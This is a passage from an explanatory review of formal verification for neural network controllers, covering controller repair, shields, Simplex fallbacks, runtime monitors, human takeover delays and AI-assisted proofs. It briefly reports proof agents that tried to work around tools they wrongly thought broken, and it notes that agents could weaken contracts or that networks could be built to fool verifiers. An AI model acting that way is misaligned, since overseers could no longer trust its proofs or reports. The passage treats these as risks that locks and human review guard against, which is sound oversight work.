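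Their version of cruise control is simple enough to work through by hand. The lead car keeps a constant speed, so the state consists of the distance to it and the closing speed between the two cars. Every 0.1 seconds the controller picks a relative acceleration of up to 100 metres per second squared. That is about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far beyond what real brakes can do, but it makes the arithmetic easy because full braking cuts the closing speed by 10 metres per second each period. Suppose the controller coasts when it is 8.5 metres behind the lead car and closing at 40 metres per second.

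| Time (s) | If the controller coasts | If it brakes fully from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 m, closing at 40 m/s | 8.5 m, closing at 40 m/s |
| 0.1 | 4.5 m, 40 m/s | 5.0 m, 30 m/s |
| 0.2 | 0.5 m, 40 m/s | 2.5 m, 20 m/s |
| 0.3 | collision | 1.0 m, 10 m/s |
| 0.4 | | 0.5 m, 0 m/s |

ReachECO handles this case as follows, except that it works with boxes of states:

1. Forward reachability analysis finds a failing box at 0.2 seconds, because the cars collide before the next decision.
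2. The tool tries other actions in that box. Even full braking leads to a collision.
3. It goes back to the box at 0.1 seconds and looks for two safe steps in a row. Full braking leaves 1.0 metre at 30 metres per second, and the cars collide one step later.
4. It goes back to the start and looks for three safe steps. Full braking now works, so the tool records a constraint that the controller must brake in this cell and in the cells that follow.
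5. It changes the controller to satisfy the constraint and resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

Showing that the system is safe for three steps doesn't prove that it stays safe afterward, so the forward analysis has to continue, ideally until it finds an invariant set. If an action can lead to several boxes, the backward search must find a safe continuation for each.

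A rule that only forbids actions causing a collision in the next period would be useless here. It would not forbid anything until 0.2 seconds, when it is too late for any action to prevent the collision.

ReachECO also tightens its bounds before it repairs anything. It normally divides each control period into 10 segments to check the motion between samples, but uses 100 for any motion that seems to fail. It also merges boxes that lie in the same cell to save work. If a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the step without merging and discards the failure if it does not recur.

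During the search, the tool records losing states, from which no action available to it can prevent a later violation. One example is the state with 4.5 metres left at 40 metres per second. The analysis can then reject any action that leads to a losing state, without searching the later steps again.

### Conflicts, patches and the verdict "unknown"

Repairs for different failures can conflict. Suppose two boxes lie in the same cell of a steering controller, and the car must turn left from one and right from the other. The controller can give only one action per cell, so it cannot include both repairs.

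ReachECO therefore stores every safe continuation it finds, not just the first. It passes them to a constraint solver, which picks one action for each cell and tries to stay close to the original controller. If no choice works, the tool moves some of the conflicting repairs one step earlier, where a different action may steer the car into another cell. It returns "unknown" if it reaches the initial states without finding a safe continuation, or if the constraints that start there contradict each other.

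The finished repair is a small circuit that detects the changed cells and adds a correction to the action. In all other cells the correction is zero, so the controller behaves exactly as before. The repair runs in parallel with the controller and adds no delay.

Kresse and colleagues prove three results about the procedure.

Soundness means that any controller the tool returns is safe in the model, either for the stated number of steps or for all time. This guarantee depends on sound bounds on the plant's motion. The team derived some of those bounds with the help of generative AI, and reports that at least one author checked all AI-generated technical information.

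The tool always terminates, because every new constraint rules out the current controller and there are only finitely many controllers. This guarantee doesn't put a practical limit on the running time, however. The steering controller in the third experiment has 40,000 cells with up to nine possible actions in each, which allows up to about 10^38,170 controllers.

The completeness result guarantees that an exhaustive search finds a repair if some controller on the same grid, with the same actions, passes the tool's own safety analysis and the constraint solver does not time out. If such a search returned "unknown", a finer grid, other actions or tighter bounds might still help. Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational", because the number of actions can be large. In practice the tool tries only a short list of actions, so "unknown" may mean that the right one was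 not on the list.

### Cruise control, docking and the car

Before repair, the five cruise control networks each collided in between 12 and 33 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. After repair there were no collisions, and the proofs cover about 96 per cent of the states in which the cars are getting closer and a collision is still avoidable. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, partly because a collision takes 2,000 points off the reward.

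Recording or supplying the losing states made repair and verification much faster. With starting distances up to 30 metres, the process took 163 seconds on average when the tool did not record losing states, 29 seconds when it did, and 3 seconds when it was given the exact losing set, which has a simple formula in this benchmark. With distances up to 100 metres, the search sometimes had to look 11 or more steps ahead, which required too much computation with 11 possible actions. It succeeded when the team either provided the exact losing set or restricted the tool to full braking. The result for distances up to 100 metres therefore depends on an engineer who already knew what kind of action would help.

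The docking experiment is more impressive because no tool in the competition could prove the docking benchmark. Kresse and colleagues used a slightly larger initial set and followed the spacecraft until it docked, which took more than 850 steps, compared with the benchmark's 40. They certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third, which had broken the speed limit in about 24 per cent of simulated runs from the initial set, needed changes in 3,309 cells. All three are weightless controllers that the team trained itself, so the competition's own network remains unproved.

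Those 3,309 cells are less than a thousandth of a per cent of the total, but the circuit that patches them takes about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the controller's 6,900. A naive patch, which corrects every cell from which one step can break the speed limit, would need about 120,000.

In the third experiment, the car had to pass two obstacles. The repair changed 39 of the 40,000 cells and took 42 seconds. The earlier simulations were all safe but had almost never reached some of these cells, so the change may have fixed a rare fault or only satisfied a loose bound. Either way, the proof holds for the repaired controller, and a change this small probably does little harm.

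All three plants have at most four state variables. Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main open problem.

### Retraining instead

The usual response to a failed proof is to train the network further on the failures. Kresse and colleagues compared this retraining with ReachECO on cruise control. The change column gives the share of states in which the action differs from the original controller's.

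| Method | Losing set given? | Seconds | States changed | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | 2 | 8% | yes |
| Retraining weightless controllers | yes | 25 | 97% | yes |
| Retraining a ReLU network | yes | 1,760 | 48% | yes |
| Adding a local patch to a ReLU network | yes | 88 | 1% | no |
| ReachECO, full braking only | no | 19 | 13% | yes |
| Retraining a ReLU network with a safety reward | no | 47 | 41% | no |

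Retraining produced proofs when the losing set was known. Its main drawback is that it changes the controller almost everywhere, because every weight affects many states. Tests of the old controller then provide little evidence about the new one. Repeated retraining on counterexamples also may never finish.

The comparison is slightly uneven. The ReLU network started out safer than most of the weightless controllers, with collisions in 13 per cent of runs. The local patch on that network made the smallest change, and it lacks a proof only because the verifier could not read the patched network. All the networks retrained with a safety reward still had collisions, but the team tested them from demanding starts close to the losing set.

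ReachECO needs a grid of cells, so retraining or a patch of that kind may still be the only options for an ordinary network with continuous outputs.

### Shields

A shield checks the network's actions during operation, without changing the network, and replaces any action outside the control envelope with one from inside it. For the toy plant, where x′ = x + u, the envelope at state x contains all actions from −1 − x to 1 − x. At x = 0.8, the shield allows any action from −1.8 to 0.2. The state then stays in [−1, 1] with any network, so nobody has to verify the network.

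Computing the envelope is the difficult part. For cruise control, the envelope must exclude coasting at 8.5 metres, which requires knowing the same losing states that a repair does. Kresse and colleagues compare their repaired controllers to a sparse shield built into the circuit, with all the reasoning done in advance.

According to *RECREG* (2026), an algorithm can construct a classical shield that is correct by design from a formal specification and a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the process in a small grid world where an agent can slip into lava. A program computes the risk of every action in every state, and the shield hides the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Agents trained with either shield soon earned high rewards and rarely fell in. An agent trained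 without one also earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

The model used to build a shield is often uncertain. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each transition probability with a set of possible probabilities, estimated from samples, and plans for the worst case. The resulting shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under all of these possible probabilities. Its guarantee for the real system holds only with high confidence, because the samples may be unrepresentative. *RECREG* also has a version that uses a learned world model, and its guarantee requires that model to be correctly calibrated. A shield therefore avoids the need to verify the network, but its guarantee still depends on the model of the plant.

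### A verified backup controller

The Simplex architecture switches between whole controllers. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, a high-performance but unverified controller runs alongside a simple, verifiable one, and a monitor hands control to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe region.

The proof must then show that the backup is safe from every state in some recoverable region and that the monitor switches before the state leaves that region. In the toy loop, the backup u = −0.5x is safe from every state in [−1, 1]. A monitor that reads each action before it takes effect can check that x + u stays in [−1, 1]. If the monitor reads only the state, and the learned controller's actions are never larger than 0.3 in size, it has to switch as soon as |x| exceeds 0.7, because a state of 0.8 could become 1.1 before the next check.

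*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes two ways to make this check. Engineers can derive a formula in advance that looks one control period ahead. Evaluating it takes almost no computation, but the monitor will switch too often if the certificate behind the formula covers only a small region. Alternatively, the system can compute a new proof during operation when the one-step check fails. Some systems that do this verify whole sequences of commands and fall back on a stored safe sequence if the calculation takes too long.

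Handing control back to the learned controller also needs care. If the learned controller in the toy loop always pushes outwards by 0.3, the state under the state-only monitor cycles through 0.4, 0.7, 1, 0.5, 0.8 and back to 0.4, and control keeps switching between the learned controller and the backup. This loop remains safe, but in other plants repeated switching between two stable controllers can make the whole system unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the backup to keep control for a minimum time, so that the system settles before the learned controller takes over again.

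A Simplex layer suits systems that nobody can verify as a whole, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends one for that reason, as a complement to testing and proof. Its practical value depends on how often the monitor switches to the backup, because a system that runs on the backup most of the time is safe but gets little benefit from the learned controller.

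### Checking a certificate during operation

A certificate that is too large to check in advance may still be easy to check near the current state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check barrier functions that are ReLU networks this way. They argue that a machine visits only a tiny part of its state space. A grid with 100 points along each of six variables has 10^12 points to check, while a single path has only about 100.

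At each step, the monitor over-approximates the set of states that the plant could reach within a lookahead period. This requires only limits on the actions, not the controller itself. If the set contains no unsafe state, the check is finished. Otherwise, the monitor finds the part of the certificate's boundary that lies in the set and checks the barrier conditions there. A ReLU network is linear on each piece of that boundary, so each check involves only a few linear inequalities. If any check fails, the monitor triggers a fallback.

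The lookahead must cover the monitor's own delay. Suppose a new check starts every 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs 5 seconds to bring the plant to safety. A check may take up to 0.1 seconds, and the next result may arrive 0.1 seconds after that, so each result must be valid for 0.1 + 0.1 + 5 = 5.2 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound with this allowance, provided every check finishes on time.

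They tested it on one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. A static verifier proved a certificate with two layers of 8 neurons in 50 seconds and one with four such layers in 253 seconds. It refuted one with 16 layers of 16 neurons in 6 seconds, and timed out after two hours on one with 8 layers of 16 neurons. The monitor's checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a lookahead of 20 seconds. The monitor also found violations in the certificate on which the static verifier had timed out.

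These times are well under the 100-millisecond interval, but they are averages, and the soundness proof requires every check to be fast enough. Checks get slower near the edge of the certified region, where the monitor has more pieces to examine and less time to spare.

A longer lookahead also produces more warnings. With the refuted certificate, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. Most of those warnings did not necessarily mean that the satellite was in danger, because the lookahead set includes states that the controller would never have steered towards. An operator would have to decide how many needless fallbacks are acceptable.

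The resulting claim is also weaker than an ordinary certificate's, which covers unlimited time. The monitor establishes only that the satellite is safe for the next few seconds. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fallback may come too late if the satellite is already close to leaving the certified region.

### When a person can be the fallback

Every fallback needs time, and a monitor must allow for it. With the brakes assumed in the emergency braking problem described earlier, a car closing at 30 metres per second on a stationary obstacle needs about 57 metres to stop. Each second of delay before braking adds 30 metres.

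Delays are much longer for people than for software. Most of the measurements come from self-driving cars that may ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Its published version cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which the mean times of different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

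Drivers taking over from automation need more time after their first input to regain control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. In the slowest of 540 cases, regaining control took 21.20 seconds. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, drivers took 3.98 seconds on average to make their first input, but the slowest took 16.30 seconds.

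| What happens before the car brakes | Delay (s) | Distance needed at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic backup acts after one control period | 0.1 | 60 m |
| Driver reacts, average of study means | 2.72 | 138 m |
| Driver reacts and regains control, average of one study | 7.01 | 267 m |
| Driver reacts, slowest case in another study | 16.30 | 546 m |

A monitor timed for the average driver would warn many drivers too late. To allow for those slowest to react, it must warn more than half a kilometre ahead, where it would raise many false alarms that drivers may learn to ignore.

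Some cars give far less warning than even the average driver needs. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds.

An earlier warning also makes drivers more likely to look at the road before taking control. In a simulated driving study, *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, fewer than 2.6 per cent of participants took control before looking back at the road when the system had first asked them to watch it, compared with between 18 and 26 per cent when it had not.

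*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* turns this into a rule. It compares the total time a driver needs to react, take hold of the controls and stabilise the car with the time left before the car gets too close to the hazard. If too little time is left, the car raises the warning level and automatically starts braking or avoiding the hazard. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies that found some situations in which drivers could hardly ever stabilise the car. Those studies recommend that the car stop in those situations without asking the driver.

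A person can serve as the fallback only if the plant stays safe for as long as a slow person needs to respond, and stays safe even if nobody does. In most vehicles, a verified automatic controller must therefore act first and keep the vehicle safe while the person takes over.

The time available to intervene depends on the specification as much as on the machine. In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft flying straight towards its target from the nearest corner of the initial set would take more than four minutes to arrive, and a person could use that time to decide whether to abort the approach. But the spacecraft may start so close to its speed limit that full thrust in the wrong direction would exceed the limit in less than a tenth of a second, so only an automatic device can enforce that limit.

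## Dividing the proof between tools and people

When automatic tools cannot finish a proof, people can do part of it. They can prove a control envelope for the plant and have a tool verify the network, or they can help an automatic prover with individual goals it cannot prove alone. Either approach can produce a complete proof. A reviewer can also accept an unproved goal based on tests or engineering judgement, but the final claim then depends on that decision.

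### A hand-proved envelope and a tool for the network

A person can often explain why a braking rule is safe for all time, but could not analyse a network with hundreds of neurons. Network verifiers have the opposite strengths. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, combine the two in a method called VerSAILLE:

1. An engineer describes the plant and a control envelope as a program, and proves in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that every run of the program is safe. For some plants the literature already contains such a proof.
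2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a monitor formula, which states which actions the envelope permits in which states.
3. A network verifier searches the invariant set from the first step for a state in which the network's action breaks the monitor formula.
4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the network only ever does what the envelope permits, so the envelope's safety proof covers the network too.

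KeYmaera X uses differential dynamic logic, in which [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every run of the program α. A program can choose between alternatives, test a condition, follow a differential equation for a while, and repeat. The claim about a control loop has the form

start → [(control; plant)*] safe,

where the star stands for any number of repetitions, so the claim has no time limit.

Teuber and colleagues use the simple cruise control from the repair experiments as their running example. The lead car keeps a constant speed. Let p be the distance between the cars, w the closing speed, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between two decisions. The envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations when p and w meet certain conditions.

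Physics suggests the invariant. Full braking from closing speed w takes w²/(2B) metres, so the car can still avoid a collision as long as

p > w²/(2B).

With B = 100 and w = 40, that is 8 metres. If the controller holds an acceleration a for the time T, the closing speed becomes w + aT and the distance becomes p − wT − aT²/2. If the cars are still closing at that point, the envelope can permit a whenever

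p − wT − aT²/2 > (w + aT)²/(2B).

When a = −B, the extra terms on the two sides cancel and leave the invariant, which confirms that full braking is always permitted. Coasting at 40 metres per second with T = 0.1 requires p − 4 > 8, so the car may coast only if it is more than 12 metres away. Checking the end of the period is enough, because the margin p − w²/(2B) never grows while the cars are getting closer.

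B and T are symbols in this argument, so one proof covers every braking strength and control period. An engineer who retrains the network only has to repeat the third step.

Suppose the network coasts when the gap is 10 metres and the speed is 40 metres per second. The gap shrinks to 6 metres, but the car needs 8 to stop, so no later action can prevent a collision. The verifier would report this state as a counterexample. As with certificates, the real control loop may never reach that state, so someone still has to find out whether the car can crash. A stricter envelope would also reject some harmless actions.

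The braking distance also causes a technical problem, because it is quadratic and ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' second contribution, Mosaic, first replaces each curve by linear approximations. For closing speeds between 30 and 40, for example,

0.35w − 6.125 ≤ w²/200 ≤ 0.35w − 6.

A distance above the upper line is certainly enough, and one below the lower line is certainly too short. Only distances between the lines, which are at most 12.5 centimetres apart, remain undecided. When the linear verifier finds a possible violation, Mosaic extends it to a region of inputs on which the network is linear, and an SMT solver checks that region against the exact formula. The procedure is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks.

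Teuber and colleagues tested their implementation on cruise control, steering under uncertainty and the vertical collision avoidance benchmark. Collision avoidance suits the method because earlier research had worked out which advisories are safe. They proved the aircraft networks safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others, the networks were unsafe, and the tool listed every region of counterexamples. Engineers can use these regions for retraining or assign them to a fallback controller. Approximation errors prevented the closed-loop tools in their comparison from giving guarantees for unlimited time.

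The method requires someone to know how to keep the plant safe, which for a quadrotor with 12 state variables may be as hard as the original problem. The theorem also assumes that the network verifier is sound. KeYmaera X checks the plant proof but not the verifier's result.

### When a prover stops and asks

Tools and people also share the work of proving the envelope. In *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE*, Mitsch and Platzer (2017) give three reasons why automation gets stuck: the model is wrong, an invariant is missing, or the arithmetic is intractable. Their example is a person who starts at height x ≥ 2 on an escalator moving up at speed v ≥ 0. The person may step down, which lowers x by 1, whenever x > 1. The claim is that x never falls below 0.

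The program repeats without limit, so the prover needs a loop invariant. If the user supplies x > 0 as the invariant, three goals remain: it must hold at the start, imply the claim, and stay true after each repetition. KeYmaera X splits the last goal into two cases, stepping down and riding up, and proves both.

Suppose the modeller forgot the condition x > 1. The step-down goal would then be that x > 0 implies x − 1 > 0, which fails at x = 0.5. The model really is wrong, because three steps down from 2 lead to −1.

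A failed goal can also be harmless. If the condition is in place but the invariant omits v ≥ 0, the riding-up goal fails for v = −1. Yet the escalator never runs backwards, since v starts non-negative and nothing changes it. Adding v ≥ 0 to the invariant repairs the proof. KeYmaera X has a counterexample tool that finds such values, but the user has to decide whether they reveal a fault in the model or a gap in the proof. The interface helps by showing the steps from the original claim to the open goal.

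A small trusted kernel checks every proof step, so a user's mistaken step fails instead of producing a false theorem. Mitsch and Platzer had only anecdotal evidence of how well the interface works and had not yet run experiments on it.

Network verifiers leave goals that are harder to read. When branch and bound runs out of time, it leaves a list of boxes and neuron splits, and nobody can prove a statement about 300 ReLUs by looking at it. People can help more by finding a lemma about the plant that turns a long reachability problem into an easier question about the network.

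### Evidence from software proofs

The best recent evidence on how people and AI provers share this work comes from projects that verify ordinary software. None of the projects below involves a neural controller or a physical plant.

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic code into Lean and gave the resulting goals to two AI provers. The provers reliably proved goals involving branches in the code, linear arithmetic and routine unfolding of definitions. People still had to find loop invariants, choose library lemmas for algebraic identities, and decide which axioms should describe outside components. These findings, reported in May 2026, rest on two completed theorems and some informal experiments, and Klaus and colleagues expected the division of work between provers and people to change.

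The division of proof work between tools and people seems to have shifted within months. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that receives the top-level contracts and a trusted library, then writes all the internal specifications and proofs. It needed 11.4 hours and $467 of model use. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents produced about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, at an estimated few dollars per line of verified code.

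Agents now propose loop invariants as well. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) applied a ten-step workflow to 37 published algorithms, with Claude models writing the invariants and proofs. Before attempting a proof, the workflow tests on random inputs whether each invariant is true in the states that occur, whether the program preserves it, and whether the proof needs it. Many verifications took between a few hours and a few days. Unlike a published algorithm, a trained network doesn't come with an explanation of why it works.

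In that workflow, a person reviews and approves the contract, and a lock then prevents the agent from changing it. The lock also covers every definition the contract uses, because changing a definition can weaken the contract without changing its text. The same could happen in a cruise control proof, where "the car keeps its safe distance" is easy to prove if somebody redefines the safe distance as zero. Wesselink and colleagues also describe people changing the strategy when the agent gets stuck, for instance by asking it to look for facts that several unfinished goals share.

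*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes the most explicit requirement for human approval. The work concerns existing C code in a widely used compression library. An agent may edit only its own proof file and may never change a definition, theorem statement or contract. If it finds that a goal can't be proved as stated, it proposes one exact change to the contract and explains why the change is unavoidable and why the new contract is true of the code. A person must approve the change before another agent applies it and repairs the proofs that depend on it.

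The largest proof took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days and has 183,268 lines, far more than anyone would read. The proof assistant Rocq rechecks it, so people read the models and contracts instead. The agents still needed some supervision when diagnosing problems, because they sometimes mistook a proof that ran too slowly for a broken tool and tried to work around it.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a similar project on the protocol that encrypts Signal's messages. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that agents produced over three million lines of Lean proof, while Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 6.5 million. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and models wrote the specifications together, human experts reviewed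 every one, and agents produced the proofs. Agents then audited the result and marked about 1 per cent of the codebase for a second look by a person. The process took four weeks. As a test, the team put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved both versions insecure.

Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as writing that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". According to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), Swarat Chaudhuri told Wired that the team does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs without control. Google did not disclose the cost.

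It is uncertain how much of this carries over to controllers. Envelope proofs resemble software proofs, since both need invariants and a checker with a small kernel. In LLM2Cert, language models have already proved conditions about simple plants in Lean. Bounding the network is a different kind of problem, and specialised verifiers will probably remain the better tools for it. People would still decide what the proof should establish and what it may assume, as they do in the software projects.

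### Proved goals and accepted goals

A proof report should record how each goal was settled, because that determines what the final claim can say.

| Status of the goal | Basis | What the final claim can say |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by a tool | A sound tool's verdict | The requirement holds in the model |
| Proved by a person, machine-checked | A proof assistant accepted every step | The requirement holds in the model |
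| Proved on paper | An argument that other people have read | The requirement holds if the argument has no gap |
| Accepted | Tests, simulation or experience | The requirement holds if the accepted goal is true |

A human proof that a machine has checked is as strong as an automatic one, because the kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever found it. The files of Klaus and colleagues contain both manual and AI-written proofs. Accepting a goal without a proof gives less assurance, even if the same expert is just as confident, because no one has ruled out a counterexample.

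Proof assistants track which statements have been proved and which are only assumed. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and both theorems that Klaus and colleagues' prover proved had previously been marked "sorry". Rocq has a command that lists every assumption a finished theorem depends on. Shlyakhtun and colleagues ran it on every proof they reported to check that no agent had added an axiom.

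Even a complete proof depends on parts accepted without proof. The liblzma theorems assume that functions outside their scope meet their contracts. The Signal proof treats low-level cryptography as an assumption, and Libnanews' *Signal* reports that about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description have to be trusted. Somebody chose these assumptions, but others enter a proof unnoticed. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), on AI agents that build verified checkers, reports that human and independent reviews found real defects in specifications, some of them in published standards. Yet no human had read the parsers that the project also trusted.

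In the faulty toy loop from the previous section, splitting left only [0.9, 1] unproved. If a reviewer accepts that piece after seeing 100 successful simulations, the report will wrongly state that the loop is safe from every start in [−1, 1], when it fails from x = 1. Reporting that the loop is safe if the condition also holds on [0.9, 1] would be correct and would direct an engineer to the faulty piece.

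More simulation helps, but it bounds the failure rate rather than proving that the controller never fails. If 3,000 independent runs contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Like the conformal bounds, this is an average, so the controller can still fail from a small part of the initial set.

Reviewers have to accept some statements about the world without proof because no calculation can settle them, such as how far a camera's estimate may be off in fog. It is harder to justify accepting a purely mathematical goal because a tool timed out, since the reviewer can usually ask for a smaller initial set or a runtime monitor and keep a claim that is fully proved.

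### What a hand-off should contain

The agent reports in the liblzma project are a good starting point for handing an open goal to a person, but a controller needs more context than a C function. The reviewer needs to know:

- the exact goal, and the claim that depends on it
- the region of states in which it is open
- the assumptions about plant, sensors and timing
- which tools and settings have failed, and how
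- the runs that came closest to a violation
- which decisions the reviewer may take

The last item keeps a reviewer from quietly changing the requirement to solve the problem. The runs that came closest to violating a goal matter because they show how much margin it has. If the margin is comfortable, the goal probably needs a tighter bound, but if there is almost none, the goal may be false.

The example below uses the spacecraft docking benchmark, which no tool in the 2026 competition fully solved. The tool results are real, but the hand-off and the review are invented.

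| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | The speed stays below the distance-dependent limit for 40 seconds |
| Open region | Starts with at least one velocity component above 0.14 metres per second in size, three quarters of the initial set |
| Assumptions | The benchmark's equations, exact measurements, one decision per second with constant thrust in between |
| Attempts | CORA: unknown after 95 seconds, reachable set exploded. JuliaReach: unknown on the full set, verified with both velocity ranges halved |
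| Closest known case | The corner nearest the target, with a speed of 0.396 against a limit of 0.403 at the start |
| Permitted decisions | More computing time, a lemma, a smaller region, a monitor, acceptance with reasons, or refusal. The limit and the equations may change only with the specification owner's approval |

The engineer who receives the goal looks for a lemma about the margin, which is the speed limit minus the speed. The limit falls by about 0.002 metres per second for every metre of approach. By a rough calculation that includes orbital motion, the margin shrinks by less than 0.002 metres per second each second when the thrusters are off. So if the thrust slows the spacecraft by at least 0.002 metres per second squared whenever the margin is below 0.005 metres per second, the margin cannot reach zero. Full thrust along one axis provides about 40 times that deceleration. The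 lemma would replace a 40-second reachability problem with a question about single decisions of the network.

The reviewer rejects this version because it assumes that the thrust can change at any moment. The controller holds each thrust for one second, and full thrust in the wrong direction can break the limit within a tenth of a second. The engineer corrects the lemma to require that, from every state with a margin of at least 0.005, holding the network's thrust for one second keeps the margin positive throughout and leaves it at 0.005 or more at the end.

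Every start has a margin of at least 0.007, so the rest follows by induction over the 40 decisions. If a proof assistant checks the induction and a sound tool verifies the one-second condition on every state the argument covers, the original goal counts as proved, even though a person had the idea.

Suppose instead that the tool finds a state with a margin of 0.006 from which the network does not brake in time. This refutes the lemma but not the goal, and no simulated run from a permitted start reaches that state. Before deciding whether to accept the goal, the reviewer asks the operator how fast the spacecraft can be moving at handover. If the operator can keep both velocity components within 0.14 metres per second, the reviewer limits the claim to the region JuliaReach has proved and requires a check before the network takes control. Otherwise, the goal stays open until there is a monitor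 with a tested fallback or a different controller.

The record should then read "narrowed", not "verified". It should name the reviewer, give the reason, and identify the exact versions of the network and the plant model, because retraining the network or changing the model reopens the goal.

### Aviation guidance

Aviation had certification rules for formal methods before neural controllers became a concern. The standards body RTCA published DO-333 in 2011 as a supplement to the main standard for airborne software, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued it as ED-216. The supplement lets formal analysis replace some testing if the method is sound and the developers state and justify their assumptions. Under that rule, an unproved goal that a reviewer accepted would count as an assumption that the developers must justify.

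DO-333 was written for conventional software, in which reviewers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. For machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 that sorts applications by how much authority the human user keeps. It leaves reinforcement learning for later guidance, although many neural controllers are trained that way. *ForMuLA*, a 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, examines formal methods for trained networks. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have drafted a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324.

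The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* warns against describing AI systems as if they were people, so that responsibility stays with those who design and operate them. For a proof, this means that a named person, not the tool, has to answer for each goal accepted after the tool returns "unknown".

No neural controller in service appears to have a public record showing that people proved an envelope, a tool checked the network against it, and named reviewers settled the remaining proof goals. The networks that Teuber and colleagues verified are research benchmarks.

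## How far verdicts and reviews can be trusted

A sound algorithm never returns "verified" when the control loop can break its specification in the model. But the program that runs the algorithm may contain bugs, and it rounds numbers, often differently from the machine that runs the controller. People decide whether the specification and the model are right, and experiments suggest that they are not very good at it.

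### Rounding

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in single precision and 16 in double precision. Every operation rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the answer, as *No Soundness in the Real World* points out.

Suppose the toy network has three copies of the neuron ReLU(x), with weights 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and −0.5. In exact arithmetic this is the same controller as before, because the two large weights cancel. At x = 1 the action is the sum of the three weights. In single precision, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so subtracting 0.5 from −100,000,000 changes nothing.

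| Order of addition | Action at x = 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 − 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

A verifier that computes in double precision will prove that the next state is at most 0.5, even though the state stays at 1 forever on a chip that uses single precision and the second order of addition.

Floating-point error has led real verification tools to make false claims. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied claims of robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. They found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks whose architecture and weights made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

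Careful tools round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so that the computed range contains the exact result. This makes a tool sound for exact arithmetic, but the deployed controller's own arithmetic is inexact. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks built to detect the order or precision of arithmetic operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested in the paper gave wrong verdicts on such networks.

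An ordinary trained network is unlikely to contain such a trap, though a supplier with a reason to cheat could build one in. In ordinary networks, the margin in the proof is usually larger than the rounding error. Adding n numbers in single precision, in any order, gives an error of at most about (n − 1) × 0.00000006 times the sum of their absolute values. For the original toy network, this bound is about 0.00000003, and the certificate x² − 1 tolerates errors of up to 0.5 in the action. For the version with the huge weights, the bound is about 24, so the proof correctly fails.

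### Bugs in verifiers

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, cited in the first section on inconclusive verdicts, tested eight general software verifiers. On average, they solved about 11 per cent of the problems correctly and gave an incorrect verdict on about 3 per cent, so roughly one definite verdict in five was wrong.

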